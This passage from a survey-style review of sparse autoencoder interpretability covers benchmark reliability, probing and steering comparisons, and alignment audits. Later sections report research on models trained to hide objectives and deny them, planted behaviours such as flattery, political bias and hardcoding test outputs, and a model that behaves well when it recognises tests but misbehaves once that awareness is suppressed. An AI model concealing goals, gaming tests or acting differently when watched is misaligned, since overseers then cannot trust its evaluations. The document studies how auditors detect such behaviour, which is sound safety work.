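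The encoder also matters more than the dictionary for readability, since it decides when a latent activates. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents had a label score above 0.7, which is more than one might expect from random weights but far below the trained SAE. On the other scores, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. The experiments show that a high score on one of these tests means little without a random baseline for comparison.

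A separate experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows that reconstruction predicts recovery poorly. They generated 100-dimensional artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the correct L0 and number of latents. When the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

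### The latents that contribute most

An average label score gives equal weight to a latent that activates constantly and one that activates once in a million tokens. An auditor who reads the largest latents for each token will see the constantly active one far more often. Zhang and Wang therefore ranked latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of a token's total latent activation. If a token has two active latents with values 3 and 1, their shares are 75% and 25%.

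Zhang and Wang sampled more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and scored them with the ranking test. The judge put the three passages in the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for some designs, such as BatchTopK, where the score rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap, which Zhang and Wang think might be because the ones they trained had a higher L0.

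The overall difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, but it persisted among latents that came on equally often and after the language models that wrote and judged the labels were swapped. A lower score does not prove that a latent has several meanings, because a single meaning can also be hard to put into words. Better evidence for mixed meanings comes from 210 SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on artificial data with known concepts, where the dominant latents were less likely to come on only within a single concept.

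Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, meaning latents with almost the same direction. In one SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent activated on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first activated on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common, so two different labels would both be accurate. But adding either latent's direction to the model's activations increased the model's tendency to predict the same next token by a similar amount. Labels based on what activates each latent may therefore not show that two latents have much the same effect.

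### An audit of the standard benchmark

SAEBench is the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs, and researchers often rely on it to claim that a new design is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its metrics in three ways:

- **Repeatability.** Chanin ran each metric five times with different random seeds on the same published SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Any difference between runs is noise.
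- **Progress during training.** He applied the metrics to SAEs at many points during training. A good metric should improve as training proceeds and should separate different SAEs clearly.
- **Agreement with the truth.** He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and compared each SAE's score with how well it had recovered them.

The noise figures vary widely. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

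| Metric | Average score | Noise, as a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

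Chanin recommends against using two of the metrics. Targeted probe perturbation trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and removes the latents that matter most to one probe. The score is higher if that probe's performance drops much more than the others'. At the usual setting of 10 latents, the score was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. With 50 or more latents, the score got worse as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

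Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When 10 latents were removed, the score correlated with recovery of the true directions (0.65), but a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 500 were removed, the correlation was −0.64, so SAEs that recovered the directions better tended to score lower. Baker and Li's comparison of variational and ordinary SAEs, which had mixed results, relied on these two benchmarks.

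The most reliable metric was sae-probes, which trains classifiers on a few latents at a time for 113 datasets, up from five in the original version. In the artificial data, a similar test with one latent had a correlation of 0.70 with recovery when the target was a single feature that the SAE had room to learn. But with 16 latents the scores reached a ceiling. Nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Even sae-probes separated four closely related designs poorly, and on many of the other metrics the apparent winner depended on the random seed used in training.

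Of the six scores, only the label score tests whether words can describe a latent. Chanin could not check it against the truth because artificial features have no meaning in words. The score varies little when the measurement is repeated, but it could still measure the wrong thing. If the noise was similarly low in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, their gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between the trained and partly random dictionaries was large enough to be real.

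### Controlling for lucky matches

Searching thousands of latents for one that matches a concept will turn up some that match by chance. If a dictionary has 32,768 latents and none is related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 1,600 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that generates a fake counterpart for each latent. The counterparts have the same correlations with one another and with the other real latents as the originals do, but the method generates them without using the sentiment labels.

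Enkhbayar applied the method to an SAE for Pythia 70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative:

1. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and generated a knockoff for each.
2. He trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
3. For each latent, he calculated W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
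4. He selected the latents whose W was at least t, choosing the smallest t for which (1 + the number with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) was no more than 0.1.

A latent unrelated to sentiment is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents with a strongly negative W therefore estimates how many have a strongly positive W by chance. The method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because the ratio had to stay below 0.1. On average, at most 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

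That guarantee holds only if the knockoffs accurately imitate the real latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell curve, but SAE latents are often exactly zero, so the true error rate could be higher. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so a latent it leaves out may still carry information about sentiment. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations therefore does not follow. He measured the classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences he used to train it. He also kept only the most active latents, which excludes rare ones that an auditor might want.

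An auditor can use knockoffs to find latents associated with a known property, but not to test whether anyone can read them. Seven of the ten highest-ranked latents were active on more than half of the sentences, and Enkhbayar did not label any of them. The method would be most useful before labelling, to shorten the list of candidates.

### Latents compared with neurons, and what people have judged

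These objections concern how much a good score proves, but there is separate evidence that latents are easier to read than the neurons they replace. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of SAE with the neurons of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, on five datasets of words and sentences. It measured how much the distribution of each unit's values differed between concepts, using a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two concepts such as sports and law, this distance is zero if the unit takes the same values equally often for both, and reaches its maximum if the two sets of values never overlap. SAE latents separated the concepts better than neurons did.

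The comparison avoids some weaknesses of label scores because it uses known concepts and needs no language model to write or judge a description. But it covers only concepts researchers chose in advance, and a latent can separate sports from law without having a meaning that fits in a short label. The size of the advantage may also depend on which neurons researchers use for comparison. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders are only slightly more interpretable than units already in the model's MLP layers.

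People have judged latents directly in at least two projects. In a blind rating by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, raters found JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs about equally readable. In the hand-written labels that McCann reanalysed, experts described hundreds of latents in about three words each but gave many of them the same description. Both projects record how a latent looked to the person examining it. A stricter test would give one person's label to a second person, who would predict which unseen passages activate the latent. The passages would include weak activations and hard negatives.

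## Do readable latents predict and explain behaviour better than simpler tools?

An auditor can use an accurate label to know when a latent activates, but auditors usually also want to predict, change or explain what a model does. They can already predict behaviour with linear probes, and control it by prompting the model or adding a single direction to its activations. A dictionary of latents takes far more resources to build than any of these tools, so it has to outperform them or do something they can't.

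### Latents against linear probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text and trained five kinds of classifier on these activations, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and a small neural network. For the SAE version, they encoded the same activations, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those alone.

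They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. To imitate a researcher choosing among tools, they picked the best method for each dataset on validation examples and then measured it on separate test examples, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the test score if it sometimes scores best on the validation examples by luck.

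Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when training data were scarce or poor. They had expected latents to help most in those conditions, because a classifier built on a few meaningful latents has less to learn. The result held at every setting as they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

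The labels helped explain some of these failures. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the eight latents that best separated the classes included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments, which had presumably matched by chance. When a language model ranked the eight by relevance and the researchers kept only the top one, the AUC on the altered texts rose by 0.024. It rose by 0.052 on a second task, but a third seemed to require all eight.

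Latents can't add information to the activation and can only make what is there easier to use. Some studies report that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to positive results on Gemma models, where the SAE classifiers were compared with classifiers that used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let both kinds of classifier use every token, the apparent advantage of latents shrank.

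*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The test texts included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. SAEs still detected concepts less well than difference-in-means, which averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs labelled examples, but 144 per concept were enough, and a language model could write them for less than a cent. The result doesn't show that the dictionaries lacked the right latents, because a latent with the wrong label would also fail.

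In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent and said it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) cite this decision as a sign of wider pessimism in their paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. The company didn't abandon SAEs, and it released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later in 2025.

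### Changing one latent and nothing else

To test what a latent does, or to steer with it, researchers change its value and let the model continue from the edited activation. Let h be the activation, z its latent values, z′ the values after the edit, and D the dictionary's directions. The edited activation is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

In the example at the start, the activation was (2.1, 1.9, 0.1, −2.0), with latent 3 (French) at 2 and latent 6 (dogs) at 4. Setting latent 6 to zero subtracts four times its direction and leaves (0.1, −0.1, 2.1, 0).

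A cruder edit replaces the whole activation with the decoder's output for z′, which is (0, 0, 2, 0) here. This also deletes the reconstruction error, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0). If the model's answer then changes, nobody can tell whether the missing dog latent or the missing error caused the change. The error can matter a great deal, since deleting it damaged GPT-4's predictions in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

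The formula above avoids this confusion because it keeps the error, as Chanin and colleagues did in their first-letter tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that even with the error kept, a large edit can produce an activation that the model would never reach by itself. They recommend using values that the latent takes naturally, comparing the edit with a random one of the same size, and checking for effects on unrelated tasks.

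### Steering with latents and with plain directions

Wu and colleagues also tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, which were inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion makes the final score 0. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). SAEs again did worse than difference-in-means.

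Prompting is a strong baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is less relevant to an auditor who wants to know what a part of the model does. Difference-in-means is the fairer comparison because, like steering with a latent, it adds a direction to the activations.

Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, compared these methods on a different task, making a model answer in a chosen language whatever the language of the question. They used 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the answers' relevance, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

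| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means on activations | 84.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting in English | 67.7 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE latents | 42.3 |

The plain direction, which is the difference between the average activations for two languages, scored twice as high as the one from the SAE. The SAE direction is the decoded difference between the average latent values, which equals the difference between the average reconstructions. It therefore lacks any part of the language difference that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and adding the reconstruction error back to each activation doesn't restore that part to the direction.

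Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error and thin coverage of some languages in the SAEs' training data as causes of the gap. The scores by language fit the second explanation. The SAE method scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, where the plain direction scored 84.6. However, SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers, while the researchers could try the plain direction at every layer, so the experiment does not show how much of the SAE method's worse performance came from the dictionary itself. The plain direction did not work well for every language either. It scored 8.5 for Tibetan, compared with 38.2 for a prompt in Tibetan.

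Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because of how it chose and labelled latents. Their method drops the machine-written labels and uses texts that already carry labels:

1. For each text, it calculates the share of tokens on which a latent is on.
2. It predicts that the text has a property, such as being about baseball, if this share exceeds a threshold.
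3. It compares the predictions with the known labels and scores the latent by F1, with an adjustment that makes the scores for rare and common labels comparable.

F1 depends on both precision and recall, so it helps rule out latents for a broader or narrower category. For example, a latent for home runs would have high precision for baseball but low recall. Jørgensen and Hansen steer by holding the chosen latent at a fixed value on every token and keeping the reconstruction error.

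With latents chosen by the full selection procedure, SAEs came close on AxBench to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, but still did worse than prompting. This is good evidence that the dictionaries contained useful directions that the original labels had not identified. But the procedure needs labelled texts, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they could be used without them. An auditor who has such texts could use difference-in-means without training a dictionary.

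### Whether more readable dictionaries steer better

If readable latents were also the ones that control behaviour, an auditor could use label scores to choose a dictionary for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs. They trained five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity on three language models, with about 16,000 latents in each SAE. For each SAE, they measured how well labels predicted when latents activate, then steered with 100 labelled latents and scored the results as AxBench does.

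Kendall's coefficient measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the more readable SAE steers better in every pair, 0 if it does so in half of the pairs, and −1 if it does so in none. The result was 0.298, so the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. A label score therefore helps only a little in choosing an SAE.

The relation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero. The relation also varied by SAE design, with a coefficient of 0.42 for JumpReLU and no clear relation for Gated SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen question whether steering needs a low L0, because they found usable latents in both sparse and less sparse Gemma Scope dictionaries.

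Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents can't steer, so they looked for a way to pick out those that can. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing latents by the size of this change raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. When they compared dictionaries using only the selected latents, the relation between readability and steering disappeared. The selection itself may partly explain this, because dictionaries probably differ less in how well they steer when only their strong steering latents are used.

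A latent's label describes what makes the encoder switch it on, but steering uses only the latent's direction in the dictionary. A latent can therefore switch on in a clear and consistent set of texts while its direction has little effect on the model's next token, or it can strongly affect the output without having a clear set of triggers.

### How an edit can use a route the model does not

Successfully steering a model with a latent still doesn't explain the model's behaviour. A latent might be on for one input and off for another, and changing it might swap the model's answers, even if the model normally distinguishes the two inputs in some other way. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example of this, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues.

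Suppose an activation has three entries, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while input B produces (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first entry differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for both inputs. The difference in output therefore comes entirely from the third entry.

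Now suppose a latent has the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and its encoder measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Its value is about 1.41 for A and 0 for B, so it distinguishes the two inputs perfectly. Copying its value from A to B adds (1, 1, 0) to B's activation, and the output becomes 1, as it was for A. The edit changes the output through the second entry, which plays no part in the model's normal behaviour, and leaves the third entry at zero. The matching output therefore makes the latent seem to explain why the model treats A differently, even though the edit doesn't reproduce how the model normally does so.

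Removing the latent doesn't reveal the mistake either. Subtracting (1, 1, 0) from A's activation leaves (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, as it would if the latent were the cause. But the edit has changed the second entry to −1, a value it has for neither input. An auditor could find the problem by changing the first two entries separately. Changing the first has no effect on the output, and the second doesn't distinguish A from B.

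If a model calculates something in two places, removing a latent from one of them may change nothing even though the model uses that latent. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a latent is irrelevant because editing it has no effect, and a large effect doesn't prove that the latent is part of the model's ordinary reasoning.

### Latents that predict errors but rarely correct them

Real dictionaries also contain latents that correlate with a behaviour but do little to cause it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using two small Gemma 3 models, the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and eight datasets. It comes from the same team as the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues.

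Classifiers that used latents at the final token of the prompt separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715. But a latent can predict errors for uninteresting reasons. If a model does badly whenever the right answer is C, for example, a latent that responds to the letter C will predict its errors. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore asked each question with several layouts and answer orders, and scored every latent for how much it depended on the option letter, the layout, the order or the topic. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this and other filters. From these, the researchers selected 55 whose directions pointed towards or away from the right answer.

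They then edited one latent at a time, setting it to zero or its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. Editing the selected latents in the question or the list of options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen latents. The selected latents therefore had some influence, but more than 41,000 edits produced only 35 corrections and turned 36 right answers into wrong ones. The direction of the effects also varied across layouts and answer orders. At the final token of the prompt, editing random latents shifted the model's preferences more than editing the selected ones did.

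The contrast between prediction and cause was even clearer with HalluSAE, a method other researchers had designed to detect false statements. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted it to these questions and found that its latents predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.775. Sets of random latents reached 0.761, so almost any large set would have predicted errors about as well. At the final token, the HalluSAE latents shifted the model's preference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one about 11 times as much as the carefully filtered latents did. But they didn't reliably correct more errors, and 95.5% of them failed the check for dependence on layout, letters, order and topic.

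These experiments changed one latent at a time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. If many latents contribute a little to each error, single edits will miss their joint effect. An auditor could still use such latents to flag answers that may be wrong, but not to explain what went wrong.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for a more basic failure in a small artificial model with known features. The model squeezed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign. In a poorly trained SAE, all 22 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, but 17 of the matched latents never activated when their feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never activated when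 their feature was present.

Some of these failures arise because superposition can put two features in opposite directions, as in Elhage and colleagues' small networks. Suppose one feature adds (1, 0) to the activation and the other adds (−1, 0). If the score ignores sign, a latent with direction (1, 0) matches both perfectly. But the encoder's result for the second feature is negative and becomes zero, so the latent stays off. An auditor who monitors the latent will never see the second feature, but can still steer the model towards it by subtracting the latent's direction. A score that kept the sign would not count this latent as a match for the second feature, so part of the problem is how the match is measured.

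Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only seven closely matched a latent, and one of those seven latents had no causal effect. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common it is in real dictionaries for a latent to match a concept but have no causal effect. But like the experiments on wrong answers, this result shows why an auditor needs to check both when a latent activates and what changing it does.

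### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the negative results come from tasks that don't suit SAEs. To train a probe for basketball players or steer a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher has to name the concept first. When the concept is known, there are many good ways to detect it or act on it. SAEs are more useful, they argue, when the researcher is trying to find out what the concept is.

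One of their examples is a study of what makes readers click on news headlines. The researchers didn't want to guess at reasons in advance, so they used an SAE to list concepts found in the headlines, such as protests, economic inequality and direct requests to the reader. They could then check which of these predicted clicks. In another study, researchers examined which concepts a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem.

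A familiar concept counts as "unknown" here if the researcher doesn't know what effect it has. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. Similarly, an auditor knows what flattery and sabotage are, but often doesn't know which of thousands of such concepts affects a particular model's answers. Peng and colleagues propose using SAEs to find concepts that bias a model's outputs or that a model relies on by mistake.

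This argument also makes some of the earlier failures less damaging. A latent with low recall is a poor detector of insincere answers, but it needs to activate only once in the right place to give an auditor the idea. The auditor can then write examples of insincere answers and train a probe on the activations to detect them. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a probe or a plain direction if the target is known, and consider an SAE more attractive if many questions can draw on the same list of latents.

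The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't explain every result, however. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried latents on two discovery tasks, finding misleading patterns and finding labelling errors in datasets. The latents looked promising at first, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results. Peng and colleagues also cite growing evidence that SAEs can compete on known concepts, particularly when cost matters.

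The claim that SAEs are useful for discovery also needs its own comparisons with simpler tools. A language model can suggest concepts from a thousand headlines or transcripts without access to any activations, so an SAE's list is valuable to the extent that it contains true leads the language model would miss. Probing and steering are easier to test because researchers know the right answer in advance. To test discovery fairly, somebody has to hide a property in a model and see whether auditors with latents find it sooner or more often than auditors without them.

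## What have auditors found with sparse features?

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues hid an objective in a language model and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Later experiments on the same model suggest that access to its training data mattered more than access to latents.

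### A model with a hidden objective

Developers often train chat models with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The hidden objective was to please reward models, even where their scores are mistaken. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired it:

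1. Marks and colleagues added invented documents to the model's early training text. The documents discussed a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. According to this fictional paper, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate and dislike advice to see a doctor.
2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users.
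3. The same training taught it to conceal what it was doing.

An auditor who asks a model for an omelette recipe and gets one that includes chocolate has found a symptom. The cause is harder to find, which is that the model has learned that reward models wrongly give such recipes high scores.

People can't replay the game once they know the solution, so Trenton Bricken and another group of Anthropic researchers gave it to AI agents later in 2025. Agents with an SAE could find the objective if the SAE's training text included the invented documents, but they failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the agents may have used the SAE to search the training data indirectly, and that an SAE may have no latent for a concept its training text rarely mentions.

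The researchers built a new agent from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. The agent could talk to the model and, in some runs, search its training data. Agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" or a similar phrase and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they treated that data as the likely source of the problem and mostly searched there. A text search would therefore have been enough for an auditor who had the early training text and searched it.

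Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave some agents an SAE trained on general text, without the invented documents. This SAE did not reliably help, whether or not the agents could search the training data. Its latents represented separate symptoms, such as chocolate in recipes, but none represented the biases of reward models in general. That concept appeared repeatedly in the output of a different kind of tool, described below, so the model did represent it.

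### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing a tool on one planted objective gives little idea of how it will do on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and others cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code. The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents about it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four models per behaviour.

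The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

In the SAE runs, the agent could also call up a prepared list of latents. Sheshadri and colleagues made the list as follows:

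1. They ran the model on 50 general prompts and took the 50 strongest latents for each token at one layer.
2. A language model discarded latents whose labels concerned only grammar or other low-level patterns.
3. It also discarded tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme.

The company Goodfire had published the dictionary and its labels for the original Llama model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours afterwards, so the dictionary could not have learned latents for anything new in the 56 models.

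SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tools, none of which read activations, used a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. In the most successful version, the audited model continued raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and the agent's success rate rose to 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% when the audited model had to write the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it had to continue an answer whose opening words the helper had chosen.

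SAEs did help with one model that opposed AI regulation. It had learned this from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful investigations out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Chosen opening words, with a helper model | 15 |
| Raw text to continue, with a helper model | 15 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The SAE's list included latents for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Peng and colleagues hope auditors will use latents this way, as leads to follow up. If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would arise in under 1% of such comparisons. With 56 models to choose from, a single case could still be luck, though the relevant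 latents make that less likely. Three other tools did much better than the SAE.

In other cases, the list contained a clue that the agent missed. For the models that cheat on programming tests, one latent's label described the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. Their result applies to SAEs used by one fairly small model, and a better auditor might learn more from the same list.

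The tools' effect also depended on how the model was trained. The five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future model that hides its aims without being deliberately trained to.

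### Test awareness in Claude's system cards

Auditors inside a company can train a dictionary on the model they are investigating and compare snapshots from different stages of its training. Anthropic publishes some of its findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several of these findings concern whether a model can tell that it is being tested. If it behaves well only because it recognises the test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

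Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. To find out whether recognising the test had caused the good behaviour, the researchers looked for latents connected with test awareness. They found four that had become more active on such scenarios during training, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that these latents activated on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

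The researchers added six more latents, partly by checking which ones were active when the model mentioned a test. They then suppressed one latent at a time by steering against its direction at every token. Every latent they tried made the model mention tests less often, and some increased misconduct. They repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Answers that mentioned a test | Misconduct before steering | Highest misconduct after steering |
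|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering against ten random latents with the same strength reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misconduct, so it is unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had the same effect. Even after steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the temptation scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that test awareness accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, and that later training also improved the model in other ways.

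In longer conversations led by an auditing model, suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" latent again increased misconduct. In one scenario, the model had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally refused to train another model on the data, but with the latent suppressed it did so, while stating that this violated the policy. The model usually misbehaved by complying with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

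These experiments provide some of the best evidence that latents can help in a real audit. The researchers found four of the latents by watching what changed during training, then compared their effects with those of random latents. But testing effects in this way did not require an SAE. The researchers also made four directions without one, for example by subtracting the model's activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from those for a prompt about testing. When they steered against that direction, the model deleted incriminating files in a scenario where it had previously refused to.

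Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. The latents might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, although their labels do not suggest this, or steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. The researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the answers coherent. Ten random latents are also a small control group for a dictionary that probably has many thousands.

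In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used latents to check an explanation that another tool had suggested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a user asking the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. To find out why, they estimated how much each latent had influenced the answer. Latents for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on it.

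*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods for auditing Claude Mythos Preview, lists latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors used a similar estimate of influence to pick out the latents that mattered. Labels like these are useful leads, but they don't prove that a model is concealing something, because a latent for avoiding suspicion could also activate when the model reads about a burglar.

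Test awareness remains a problem in newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to differ between most tests and real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Tracing a bad answer to its latents

An auditor who has seen a model misbehave needs to find the cause. Earlier work at OpenAI compared a model's latents before and after harmful training, then tested the ones that had changed most. But this requires both versions of the model, and the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead uses one model and prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

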